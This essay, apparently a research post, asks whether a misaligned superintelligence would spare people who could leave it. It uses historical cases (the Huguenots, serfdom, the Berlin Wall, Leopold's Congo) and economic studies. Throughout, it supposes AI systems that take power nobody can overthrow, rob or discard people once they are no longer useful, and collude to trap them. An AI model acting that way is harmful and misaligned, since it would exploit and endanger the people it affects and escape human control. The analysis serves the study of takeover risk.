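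An ASI that nobody can overthrow would have no fear of revolt. New wealth can turn out well for people who already have political power when it arrives. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so its voters could remove a government that kept the money for itself, but people under an ASI could not vote it out.

The parallel is closer when human governments compete for one ASI. A government that got most of its revenue from the ASI's activity would depend more on the ASI and less on its own citizens. The ASI could then demand more by threatening to leave, while citizens who threatened to leave would have less leverage.

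### Paying an ASI to do less harm

An ASI with no use for human output would have little reason to rob people, but it might still poison their air or water as a side effect of its work. Thompson suggests people could pay it to stop. He takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that two sides who can bargain at little cost will reach an efficient agreement whichever side has the legal right. If pollution costs people 100 and a filter costs the ASI 30, any payment between 30 and 100 leaves both better off.

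Thompson adds that people have more incentive to find a way to pay when the harm is greater, but this doesn't give them more to pay with. Money is useful to the ASI only if it can buy something the ASI wants. The ASI doesn't need their land or metals, and could take them if it did. Their labor is worth at most the computing time it saves, so if it saves 10, they can't buy a filter that costs 30. They could promise to keep out of the way, but this is worth only what the ASI would otherwise spend to remove them.

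People could therefore buy protection only where the ASI would lose very little by protecting them. They might persuade it to move a factory a few miles, but probably not to give up a continent it wanted to cover with solar panels.

Offering to pay a superintelligence can also make it more dangerous. If people pay it not to pollute, it gains by threatening to pollute more. Once they have paid, nothing makes it keep filtering its emissions. Smaller annual payments would give it a reason to continue, but only if it cared enough about future payments and people still had something to offer the following year.

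People who can pay nothing might still keep what they own if the ASIs needed property rights themselves. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi contrasts his own case for such rights with Salib and Goldstein's, in which AIs still want to employ people for jobs like maintaining data centers. Human property law protects retired people, partly because everyone else relies on the same rules. ASIs might likewise hesitate to rob people if doing so weakened the rules that protected ASIs from one another. This reason doesn't apply to Thompson's ASIs, because none of them can take anything from the others.

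### While people are still needed

An ASI might need people at first and not later. A newly powerful one would probably have few robots and would depend on people to run mines, power plants and chip factories. Restrepo describes two ways this dependence could end. If computing power limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least of it. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, workers with the remaining skills can earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learns to do their last task. Their threat to leave would be strong until then and much weaker afterward.

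Replacing human workers could take a long time. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. But an ASI that could design and build its own machines might replace people much faster.

An ASI that expects to replace people later may also act differently now. In the earlier example, stealing brings it 100 once and 10 a year afterward, while skimming brings it 40 a year. If its discount factor is 0.9 and it knows when its own machines will make the miners useless, it keeps skimming until the last year in which it needs them and then takes everything, because it no longer loses anything by driving them away.

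If people also know when the ASI will stop needing them, they may try to leave before it steals from them. The ASI then has a reason to steal a year earlier, which gives people a reason to leave earlier still, and so on back to the present. This happens only if people have somewhere better to go. If every ASI will stop needing people at the same time, leaving early doesn't help, and the theft comes in the last year that the ASI needs them.

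Salib makes the same point about war in his interview with Filan. If both sides can foresee that trade will soon have no value, they may fight now. Filan asks whether it would then be better not to investigate when that time will come. Salib answers that both sides must believe trade might continue indefinitely.

Uncertainty can preserve restraint. If the ASI in the example sees a 10 percent chance each year that it will stop needing people, its effective discount factor is 0.81, and it skims. At 30 percent, the discount factor falls to 0.63, below the threshold of 0.67, and the ASI steals. But the ASI would probably know much more than people about when its machines would be ready, so people could easily miss their last chance to leave.

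Salib hopes people would use the period of trade to shape what follows. For example, they could make an AI's right to own property depend on rules that slow further AI progress. An AI that might lose a war could accept such terms to avoid the risk, but an ASI that no government could punish would have no reason to accept them. People would therefore have to agree on the terms, and find a way to enforce them, before any AI became that strong.

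## Historical cases of subjects who could leave their ruler

Human rulers have often had to choose between taking less from people who could leave and stopping them from leaving. The famous cases show what rulers did when people began to leave, and how they treated people who no longer could. Counting these cases can't show how often exit protects people, because historians picked most of them knowing how they ended.

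### Merchants in a divided Europe

After the western Roman Empire fell, no ruler controlled most of Europe for long. The economic historian E. L. Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that this division helped Europe grow richer than the empires of Asia, partly because a ruler who mistreated productive people could lose them to a neighbor. Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that Rome's fall made Europe's rise possible. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that Europe's rival states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital".

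Critics reply that rival states also fought endless wars and taxed the same goods repeatedly. *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence* (Cox 2017) argues that the effect of rivalry on trade depends on how rulers divide the territory. In the thirteenth century, many lords each held a stretch of the Rhine, and a merchant had to pay all of them. Where rulers held separate routes between the same two cities, a merchant could take the cheapest, so each ruler had to keep his tolls low.

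Cox works out how high such a toll can go. Suppose it costs 10 to move a load over one ruler's mountain pass and 14 to move it by the best route he doesn't control, where competition has driven tolls to zero. He can charge a toll of up to 4. If he conquers the second route and the next one costs 25, he can charge up to 15. The cost of leaving limited the ASI in the zinc example in the same way.

In medieval trade between Italy and northern Europe, the count of Savoy lowered his tolls only after merchants had found another route. Late in the thirteenth century, the counts of Savoy tightened their hold on the Alpine passes, and the king of France annexed Champagne, home of the continent's main trade fairs. Both raised their charges. Merchants from Venice and Genoa then improved their galleys until they could sail to Bruges instead. The count of Savoy cut his tolls in 1295 and again in 1300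 to win them back, but the sea route kept getting safer and faster, and the fairs had all but ended by 1350.

Few records show directly how heavily rulers burdened trade, so Cox used the growth of cities to test his argument across Eurasia. Cities that trade freely tend to prosper together, while an imperial capital can grow by taking what it needs from the places around it. For 1,033 cities between 600 and 1800, he compared each city's growth in a century with growth in other cities, giving nearby ones more weight.

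Cox found no connection between a city's growth and that of surrounding cities in Western Europe before 1100. Between 1200 and 1800, an extra 1 percent of growth in the surrounding cities there went with an extra 1.42 percent in the city itself. The figure for East Asia was 0.27 percent, and he found no clear connection in the Islamic world. After he controlled for geography and for events that affected whole regions, only Western Europe still had a statistically significant positive connection.

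Europe had already been divided for centuries by 1200. What was new was the spread of self-governing towns, and of parliaments in which towns could vote on taxes. Cox therefore looked at how the connection between cities' growth changed within countries:

| Country | Before it had a parliament | While parliament controlled taxes | After parliament lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
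| England | 0.12 | 0.64 | – |
| Netherlands | −0.06 | 0.31 | – |

French merchants could still leave for rival neighboring states after 1500, but the connection almost disappeared once the Estates General, the French parliament, lost its power over taxes. Cox explains that the threat to leave, on its own, protects merchants only until a prince is desperate enough for money to seize whatever he can reach, whereas a vote lets them block him beforehand. People under an ASI could threaten to leave but would have no vote.

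A parliament could also help people in a neighboring country. Between 1200 and 1500, cities without a parliament grew in step with nearby cities that had one, but not with surrounding cities in general. Cox takes this as a sign that princes matched their neighbors' terms. In the toll example, suppose merchants fear arbitrary surcharges worth 1 on either route. If a parliament prevents surcharges on the rival route, the first ruler must cut his toll from 4 to 3. Similarly, an ASI that could bind itself might lead others to offer better terms.

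This evidence is indirect because Cox measured how cities grew, not how rulers treated people. Some of his comparisons also rest on small samples, such as the English figure for the period before Parliament, which uses only 13 observations. Merchants could also leave more easily than most Europeans because their wealth was already mobile.

### The flight of the Huguenots

In October 1685 Louis XIV ended the legal protection of the Huguenots, France's Protestants, and forbade them to emigrate. Officials sent men caught leaving to row in the galleys and imprisoned the women. According to *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung 2014), about 200,000 people got out anyway. That was roughly a quarter of all Huguenots.

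Neighboring rulers recruited the Huguenots. Frederick William of Brandenburg-Prussia wanted skilled workers, and his lands had lost many people in the Thirty Years' War. He quickly issued an edict offering abandoned houses, building materials, several years without taxes and help with the journey. Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came to his country of 1.5 million people. Hornung compared immigration lists from 1700 with records of textile workshops from 1802 and found higher productivity where more Huguenots had settled. In a later study of Berlin, Hornung (2019) found that textile production grew in districts where the Huguenot population grew.

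Undercutting Louis paid for Frederick William because he had few people and could offer newcomers separate terms.

Foreign offers to the Huguenots did not restrain Louis XIV. In 1689 the military engineer Vauban urged him to recall them. Vauban estimated that France had lost up to 100,000 people, 30 million livres, 9,000 sailors and 12,000 soldiers, and that many of the sailors and soldiers had joined its enemies. Louis refused, and Protestants who stayed in France had no legal standing until 1787.

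The Huguenots' escape helped those who left but did little for those who stayed. Even by the modern figure, France lost only about 1 percent of its population, and Louis cared more about religious unity than about the lost taxes. An acquisitive ASI would care about the loss, but it too might accept losing 1 percent of its miners if it could take much more from the rest.

### English laborers and eastern European serfs

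The Black Death, a plague that reached England in 1348, killed between a third and a half of the population. Landowners were short of workers, and the survivors could look for better pay elsewhere. The government tried to stop them. An ordinance of 1349 required people without land to work at the wages of 1346 and made it a crime to leave an employer before the agreed term ended. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 fixed daily rates, such as 3 pence for a master carpenter. In 1388 Parliament forbade laborers to leave their district without a sealed letter.

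Landowners as a group gained from low wages, but each could gain more by outbidding his neighbors for workers. The ordinance therefore also fined employers at least double whatever they paid or promised above the limit. This agreement among landowners not to compete failed because the state could not watch them all. Courts fined thousands of workers, but many landowners still paid more than the law allowed, sometimes in food or clothing instead of cash. By the middle of the next century, laborers' real wages had roughly doubled and serfdom was dying out.

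Lords in eastern Europe had more success. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a country cannot have free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work all at once. If peasants can farm free land for themselves, they have no reason to work for a landowner. Russia had plenty of land, and its government supported its cavalrymen by giving them estates, which were worthless without peasants. The government therefore took away the peasants' freedom to leave.

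Russia took about 150 years to end peasants' right to leave their lords. A law code of 1497 let peasants leave only during two weeks in late autumn, after paying a fee. In the 1580s the government began suspending this right in certain years, which it called forbidden years. A decree of 1597 gave lords five years to reclaim a runaway. Great landowners often benefited from the time limit, because they could hide other lords' peasants on distant estates until it expired. Lesser landowners petitioned against the limit, and the law code of 1649 abolished it. The code also made anyone who sheltered a runaway owe the peasant's lord 10 rubles for each year the peasant had stayed.

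Poland's lords followed a similar course. A statute of 1496 allowed only one peasant a year to leave each village, and by the eighteenth century many peasant households owed their lord three or more days of unpaid work a week.

Domar admitted that scarce labor could not fully explain serfdom, since it should also have brought serfdom back to England after the plague. One difference between England and Russia is how well lords could stop one another from taking in runaways. A peasant who reached another estate was better off only if the new lord kept him, and the Russian code made keeping him expensive. Many serfs still escaped to the southern frontier, beyond the state's effective reach. ASIs that agreed to return runaways could identify everyone who crossed a border, and might leave no such frontier.

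### East Germany before and after the wall

About 2.7 million people left Communist East Germany for the West between the state's founding in 1949 and August 1961, out of a population of about 19 million. Roughly half of them were under 25. The government sealed its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin.

At first the departures led to concessions. In 1953 the Soviet leadership noted that 447,000 people had left East Germany since January 1951, and ordered its government to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease its pressure on small businesses and churches. The concessions did not last, and the government completed its takeover of farming in 1960. Departures rose again, with about 30,000 people leaving in July 1961 alone.

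On August 13, 1961, East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began building the wall. Over the next 28 years, about 5,000 people escaped across it, and at least 140 died there. Soon after the border closed, the government pressed workers to produce more for the same pay. In January 1962 it introduced conscription, which it had avoided while young men could walk into West Berlin.

The East German government did not take everything from its captive population, however. Living standards rose during the 1960s, as one would expect if a ruler still needs its captives to work. The government also made money by letting people leave. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid it about 3.4 billion marks to release nearly 34,000 political prisoners. An ASI might likewise sell people to a rival that valued them more, though the payments would give it a reason to take more prisoners.

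The Berlin Wall kept people in only while East Germany's allies cooperated. Under a 1969 agreement, Hungary stopped East Germans from crossing its territory to the West. In September 1989 it suspended the agreement and let them through. About 340,000 people left East Germany in 1989, and the government gave up its monopoly on power by the end of the year.

### Native American nations between France and Britain

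Native nations in eastern North America bargained for decades with two empires, although they had fewer weapons and could not make guns or powder. They were not subjects of either empire, but they could choose which one to trade with and which to support in war. This gave them some of the same leverage as people who can leave their ruler.

A French comparison from 1689 shows how much a second buyer could matter. Prices are in beaver pelts:

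| Goods | English price at Albany | French price at Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| One gun | 2 | 5 |
| 8 pounds of gunpowder | 1 | 4 |
| 40 pounds of lead | 1 | 3 |
| One red blanket | 1 | 2 |

The French could seldom match English prices, so they competed with gifts, blacksmiths and military help. In the summer of 1701, the Iroquois Confederacy, an alliance of five nations south of Lake Ontario, made peace with France and its Native allies at Montreal and renewed its ties with the English at Albany. For much of the next half century, it stayed largely neutral and accepted gifts from both the French and the English.

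This position weakened as soon as France began to lose. After the French surrendered Canada in 1760, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back on gifts and restricted sales of gunpowder, which Native hunters needed to feed their families. France gave up its claims on the mainland in the 1763 peace settlement. That spring and summer, warriors from many nations, including the Odawa leader Pontiac, captured eight British forts. During the fighting, British officers at Fort Pitt gave visiting Native envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital.

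The uprising led Britain to recall Amherst, revive the gifts and trade, and ban colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains. The nations had lost much of their power to play one empire off against another, but they could still respond to mistreatment by inflicting losses, as people can in Thompson's first case.

Settlers largely ignored the ban, and the nations found only partial substitutes for France. After American independence, British officials in Canada supplied nations that were fighting the United States. In 1794 an American army defeated some of their warriors at Fallen Timbers, in present-day Ohio. The warriors fled to a nearby British fort, but its commander had the gates shut because he did not want to start a war. The following year the nations gave up most of Ohio. Having a rival power to turn to protects people only if that rival will accept the risks of sheltering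 them.

Native nations lost bargaining power partly because France left and partly because the population of the British mainland colonies grew from about 250,000 in 1700 to more than 2 million in 1770. Traders had wanted furs and officers had wanted allies, but settlers wanted land, and the nations' land came to be worth more to the colonies than their cooperation. Even at its height, the rivalry between the two empires harmed Native nations, because both empires drew them into their wars and set them against one another.

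### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908 and ran one of the deadliest colonial regimes in history there. Olson's theory might have predicted some restraint, since Leopold profited from the people's work and shared the territory with no other ruler.

Leopold began by removing other buyers. In 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its products state property and forbade people to sell rubber. He then gave private companies a monopoly over rubber in large regions. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes the two largest of these companies, Abir and Anversoise, in which Leopold held a majority stake.

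The companies demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, collecting it took about 10 of every 14 days, which left little time to grow food. Armed sentries flogged, imprisoned or killed people who fell short, and held their families hostage. Unlike the villagers Leeson studied in Angola, villagers in the Congo could not leave their rubber in the forest until a trader paid.

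A common estimate is that 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Sleeping sickness and other diseases caused many of the deaths. Casement (1904) wrote in *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement* that the district of Lukolela had 5,000 people when he knew it in 1887 and fewer than 600 when he returned in 1903. Residents blamed disease, hunger and the government's demands.

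People tried to leave. Casement visited two large villages where refugees made up half the population. In One More Voice's *Notes on Refugee Tribes Encountered in July 1903*, refugees say they fled the rubber tax, even though they owned nothing in their new home and were little better than servants there. Vos's *The Economics of the Kwango Rubber Trade, ca. 1900* connects migrations of the Yaka people near the Angolan border to the rubber trade. Leopold's government denied that people had emigrated on a large scale. Most people in the interior lived far from any other colony, and fleeing within the Congo left them under the same ruler.

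### Why Leopold did not hold back

One possible explanation is that neither Leopold nor the companies could count on the future. A VoxEU article reports that he had spent nearly all of his father's fortune on the Congo by 1890, so he needed money quickly. He had also promised other powers free trade there, and breaking that promise gave them a reason to challenge his rule. Abir's contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, but both companies left after 14.

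Insecurity on that scale may not be enough to explain the plunder. If a company expected to last 14 years on average, it faced about a 7 percent chance each year of losing its concession. This would lower a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.88, still above the threshold of 0.67 in the zinc example. The European agents who ran the posts and set the level of violence could be much less patient than the owners. Their pay depended on how much rubber they collected, and a one-in-three chance of leaving each year would put an agent's discount factor below the threshold.

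An ASI might avoid this problem by giving its subordinates its own goals, as long as it could control what it built. But a second problem would remain, because it came from the rubber supply. Most of the rubber came from vines that heavy cutting could kill, and by 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the supply in the upper Congo basin. Suppose a forest holds 100 units of rubber. Workers can collect 10 units a year for ten years, or the ruler can drive them to collect 20 a year for five years, killing many of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slow method is worth 65 units and the fast one 82. The fast method is worth more at any discount factor below 1, because the ruler has no use for the workers once the rubber is gone.

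Zinc ore runs out too, so even a patient ASI would have less reason to spare miners who were useful to it only for emptying a mine. Once the ore was gone, it would have a reason to spare them only if it wanted something else from them.

Vines also disappeared where traders bought rubber from villagers. According to *Rubber, Africa*, collectors began working in Angola's Quiboco forest in 1869 and had left no rubber there by 1875. But traders paid villagers for the rubber and did not need sentries to kill those who brought too little.

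Lowes and Montero measured the lasting harm by comparing places just inside and just outside the two companies' territories. Leopold's officials had drawn the borders along river basins when Europeans knew little of the interior, so the two sides were otherwise similar. People inside the old borders are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. Their village chiefs are also 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. Because the companies brought both monopoly and extreme violence, the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from the lack of a rival buyer.

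In *The Legacy of Rubber*, Mateu-Romero (2026) compared areas across the whole country, using night-time light as a sign of prosperity. Areas near the old rubber posts are slightly brighter than others, but officials may have chosen promising places for the posts. When he used the natural range of the rubber vine to correct for this, the posts appeared to have made areas darker, though this result is statistically weak under his strictest test. In other African countries taken together, land suited to the vine is no darker than other land, and in former British colonies it is brighter. On the Gold Coast, now Ghana, Africans sold rubber for profit and later invested some of the money in cocoa farms.

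Leopold's character alone cannot explain what he did. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, points out that Leopold was also king of Belgium at the time, so we can compare the same man under two sets of institutions. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and pressure from it helped force him to give up the Congo.

Leopold also depended on the people he was destroying, because he had no machines that could gather rubber and his companies relied on African sentries to guard African workers. One Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903, but people still fled into the forest. An ASI might be able to find everyone who fled, and it would have no need to bring them back once its machines could do the workers' jobs.

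## Statistical studies of taxation, movement and armed rulers

Economists have used house prices, tax records and village surveys to measure how much people's ability to leave limits what rulers take from them. Most of these studies cover elected governments, which voters can remove and which let people leave. Others cover gangs and rebel armies, which take by force and are more like a misaligned superintelligence.

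### What people cannot take with them

When people flee in Thompson's model, they take only part of their zinc capacity with them. In 1981 the economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz studied what a government can do with the property that stays behind. In their model, households move freely among towns with fixed borders, and each town government tries to collect as much as it can beyond what its services cost. Adding towns weakens each government but never removes its power to exploit landowners, because nobody can move land across a border. Epple and Zelenitz therefore answer yes to the question in their subtitle, "Does Tiebout Need Politics?", because landowners need a vote as well as the right to leave.

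Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, explains why an owner gains nothing by moving away to escape a property tax. Suppose living in a house is worth 10 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent, so the house sells for 200. The town then adds a tax of 4 a year and provides nothing in return. The house is worth 6 a year to a buyer after tax, so its price falls to 120. An owner who sells avoids the tax but gets 80 less for the house, and that 80 would have earned 4 a year, the same amount as the tax. The buyer moves in and pays the tax, so the town loses neither residents nor revenue. Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, extends the argument from property tax to most other taxes on people who own property.

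House prices respond to local taxes and services, and economists have disagreed about what this means. Epple and Nechyba, in *Fiscal Decentralization*, explain that it is evidence both for and against Tiebout's theory. People pay more for houses in well-run towns, so they clearly compare towns before they move. But if new towns could form freely, they would keep forming until this extra cost disappeared. A lasting price difference therefore shows that competition is incomplete.

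The same reasoning limits how much the miners gain from being able to leave. Suppose a mine yields 100 a year and the miners could earn 30 elsewhere. An ASI that leaves them slightly more than 30 keeps them all and takes almost 70, however easily they can move. Rival ASIs might raise what the miners could earn elsewhere, but the ASI that controls the ore still keeps the rest. An ASI that wants only the site, and not the labor of the people on it, has no reason to leave them anything.

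Owners who realized early that the ASI might take their land could sell it and leave, but each sale would only pass the loss to a less alert buyer. Once everyone expected the ASI to take the land, nobody would pay much for it.

### Do more governments mean smaller government?

If rivalry restrains greedy governments, as Brennan and Buchanan argued, government should be smaller where many local governments share the power to tax. In *Searching for Leviathan*, Oates (1985) compared 43 countries and the American states and found no clear link between centralization and the overall size of government.

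Later results depend partly on what local governments control. *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) covers 18 mostly wealthy countries. Public sectors were smaller where local governments raised more of the tax themselves, mainly because social security payments were lower, but larger where local governments did more of the spending. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's objection to central governments that collect taxes and share out the proceeds.

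Ding and Liu studied data from 76 countries between 1972 and 2013 and found that decentralization was associated with smaller government, but less strongly in more democratic countries. Competition among jurisdictions may restrain government more where voters have less control, though other differences between the countries could also explain the pattern.

Even a clear link between rivalry and smaller government would not prove that rivalry restrains greed. A well-meaning town government may want to build a school but cut taxes instead because it fears losing firms to a neighboring town. The government shrinks, and residents are worse off. Oates recognized that theories that don't assume a greedy government could predict the same result.

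Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, used Swiss data from 1990 to 2009 to separate the two explanations. In some Swiss municipalities citizens decide directly on local taxes, and in others they leave more to elected officials. Brülhart and Jametti assumed that taxes serve residents better where citizens decide, and examined whether small municipalities tax more or less than large ones within each group.

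A municipality's size matters because it taxes the same income as its canton, the next level of government, so driving income away also reduces the canton's revenue. A small municipality bears little of that loss and may therefore set its tax too high, even if its officials mean well. The lords along the Rhine similarly overcharged merchants, because each ignored the revenue his toll cost the lords downstream.

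Smaller municipalities set higher taxes where citizens decided directly, but this pattern disappeared where officials had more freedom. Brülhart and Jametti conclude that competition was restraining officials who would otherwise have taxed more. Their conclusion depends on how they measured good intentions, and citizens could still force a referendum even where officials had the most freedom. An ASI would be much greedier than these officials and face no such check.

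The Swiss result also shows why borders matter. Thompson assumes that each ASI has a monopoly on theft in its own area. If several ASIs could take from the same miners, each would ignore the damage to the others' income, and adding another ASI could increase the total taken.

### Who moves when taxes rise

Economists use an elasticity to measure how strongly people respond to tax. An elasticity of 1 means that when people in a place keep 10 percent less of their income, about 10 percent fewer of them live there. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research and finds that high earners and people whose skills are not tied to one place may respond strongly.

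In 2013 Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez published a study of how taxes affected where professional football players worked, using data from the top leagues in 14 European countries. They estimated the elasticity of the number of players in a country with respect to the share of earnings kept after tax. It was about 1 for foreign players but only about 0.15 for players in their home country. A later study of a Danish scheme that gave highly paid foreigners a low tax rate for a few years found an elasticity between 1.5 and 2.

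Suppose an ASI wants to collect as much as possible and takes the same share of everyone's output. If people respond only by leaving, and the elasticity $e$ is the same at every tax rate, the ASI collects the most by taking a share of $1/(1+e)$.

| Elasticity | Group with a similar estimate | Share the ASI takes | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Footballers in their home country | 87% | 13% |
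| 1 | Foreign footballers | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Highly paid foreigners in Denmark | 33% | 67% |

These figures extrapolate far beyond the tax changes used to produce the estimates. People who faced starvation would surely leave faster than footballers who faced a higher tax bill. But the gap between the first two rows suggests that the ability to leave would help people with strong ties to home the least, and that group probably includes most miners.

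The estimates may not even hold for other rich people. *Do European top earners react to labour taxation through migration* points out that earlier international studies covered very specific occupations. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu studied a 2012 California tax increase that raised rates on high incomes by up to 3 percentage points. They estimated that an extra 0.8 percent of residents in the new top bracket left the following year, mostly for states with no income tax. The state lost much more of the expected revenue because people who stayed reported less income than because others left. An ASI able to see what everyone produced would prevent much of this drop in reported income.

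Kleven and colleagues also warn that an elasticity is not a fixed fact about people, since it depends on the size of the territory, on other policies, and on whether governments coordinate their taxes. People can leave a small territory by moving a few miles, but may have to change language and profession to leave a large one. If every ruler raises taxes together, nobody saves anything by moving. Estimates from one country's tax change are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen if all ASIs took more at once.

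### An agreement to limit tax competition

Governments have tried to coordinate in this way. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. Britain, Japan, members of the European Union and others began applying it in 2024.

The agreement removes much of the reward for undercutting. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Its home country can collect the missing 10, and if the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country has then given up 10 without becoming more attractive, so it does better to collect the 10 itself.

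Countries can still compete for real activity under the minimum tax. Companies can exempt profit equal to a percentage of their payroll and physical assets, which will eventually be 5 percent. If the company in the example has 400 in wages and factories in the low-tax country, it can exempt 20 of its profit, and the extra tax falls from 10 to 8. Governments can also offer subsidies and some tax credits.

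The United States did not adopt the minimum tax rules. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let one country tax profits earned in another. Each country can still collect the minimum tax on profits those groups earn in its territory. The most powerful member therefore obtained an exception without leaving the agreement.

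ASIs could copy the design to stop any one of them from treating people better. If one took too little from its miners, the others could seize the difference from whatever those miners sold across the border. Human governments could use the same idea against a single ASI by charging it for any safeguards waived by the country it chose. The ASI would then gain nothing by moving to the most lenient country, unless it had enough leverage to win its own exemption.

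### Coltan, gold and armed groups in eastern Congo

In the 1990s the Congolese state lost control of much of the country's east, and armed groups began to tax villages and mines. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed what happened in 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people to compile its history and compared the result with private interviews.

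The study compares two minerals that differ in how easily miners can hide them. A coltan miner may produce up to 50 kilograms of ore a day, which porters carry out in large sacks. A gold miner typically finds between a tenth of a gram and 10 grams, which he can conceal or swallow. Events abroad changed the price of both. In 2000, demand from electronics makers, prompted by Sony's PlayStation 2, pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset.

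The coltan boom first brought violence, and the share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. Armed groups then settled at the mines, taxed each load as it left and protected the miners from other groups. They did this mainly near airstrips, because traders flew the heavy ore out.

When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived. They could not find the gold, so they sold work permits to the miners, taxed the village food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Sánchez de la Sierra combined the signs of a settled ruler into an index. Doubling the world price of coltan raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

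Hiding gold therefore changed where armed groups settled and what they taxed, but it did not keep them away. Even this protection depended on the groups' poor equipment, since mines in other countries use X-ray machines to find hidden gold. An ASI could probably tax gold as easily as coltan.

Easily taxed wealth also made armed groups govern less. As the coltan price rose, they dismantled the tax offices and courts they had set up in nearby villages, because taxing ore at the mine raised more money for less work. An ASI that could measure every ton of zinc would have little reason to run courts or markets for the people who mined it, unless doing so raised output.

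### Whether villagers gained from a settled ruler

Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare by their cattle purchases, the number of weddings and the number of people who moved in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under Congolese militias than in villages with no settled group, and 0.32 higher under army units that taxed for their own profit. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign interests.

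Armed groups may have chosen villages that were about to prosper. A 2003 peace agreement helps with this problem because it made many groups withdraw for reasons unrelated to any one village. When these withdrawals are used to estimate the effects, the estimated benefit of a militia rises to 0.71, and the benefit of a foreign-backed group is still indistinguishable from zero.

The foreign-backed groups had the weakest ties to the villagers and are the closest match to a misaligned ASI. A settled ruler's self-interest may therefore not be enough to make people better off than they would be with no settled ruler. The evidence is limited because villagers had to recall events from up to 20 years earlier and may have been kinder in judging groups they liked.

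One of the most brutal foreign groups did spare villages it expected to keep, although sparing people is a lower standard than benefiting them. The FDLR, which former Rwandan soldiers and militia members created after the 1994 genocide, controlled most villages in the chiefdom of Basile. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) found that the FDLR taxed these villages, ran courts in nearly all of them and rarely attacked them. In 2007 and 2008 it collected about $500 a year per village in poll tax, a fixed charge on each household, and only about $83 from pillage.

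In 2009 about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the FDLR out of these villages and into a nearby forest, but could not protect the villages afterward. Pillaging by the FDLR rose by 350 percent in the villages and did not change elsewhere. A former member of an armed group explained why some groups pillage: "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

This is direct evidence for Thompson's claim that a long horizon can restrain a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects. It comes from only 18 villages in one chiefdom, so something else that happened there in 2009 could have contributed. Henn and colleagues checked whether retaliation, fighting with the army or a wider change in FDLR strategy explained the increase, and found that none did.

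The result also suggests that an attack that ended an ASI's control of a region but left it able to raid could make it more dangerous to the people there. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later version of the research, reports that negotiating with rebels did not lead to such plunder, but damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

### Rival gangs in El Salvador

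The evidence from Congo shows how armed rulers treat people they expect to keep ruling, but not whether a rival makes them take less from those people. El Salvador allows a test of this, because two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, fought each other for territory there. In 2015 the country had the world's highest murder rate. In March 2016 the gangs agreed to stop invading each other's neighborhoods, and murders fell by nearly half.

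*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 50,000 payments that one large distributor's drivers made to the gangs between 2012 and 2019. After the pact, payments rose by 20 to 25 percent in areas where the gangs had competed, compared with areas that one gang already dominated. The distributor passed much of the cost on to shops. Retail prices for medicines rose by 8 percent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that may depend on regular medication by 9 percent.

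Drivers could not choose which gang to pay, because each gang controlled its own streets. Rivalry had still kept payments down, probably because gangs at war had less time and fewer people for collecting money. Peace left producers no better or worse off in Skaperdas's model of rival lords, but in El Salvador it made them much safer from murder and easier to exploit.

A simple comparison of neighborhoods would have wrongly suggested that competition between gangs raised extortion. Extortion was higher where gangs competed, probably because they fought hardest over the most profitable areas. Only the sudden pact let Brown and colleagues separate the effect of rivalry from the gangs' choice of where to fight. Their data come from a single company, which kept making deliveries after the payments rose. Companies that could drop a route might have faced smaller increases.

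Rivalry can also lead armed rulers to trap the people they live off. In San Salvador, two rival gangs set up checkpoints to keep out the police and each other, and stopped residents from moving freely. *Gangs, Labor Mobility, and Development* (Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi, 2025) compares households on either side of the gangs' borders. Those inside earned $350 a month less than those 50 meters outside, in a sample where the average was $625. The 1992 census, taken before the gangs arrived, shows no such gap.

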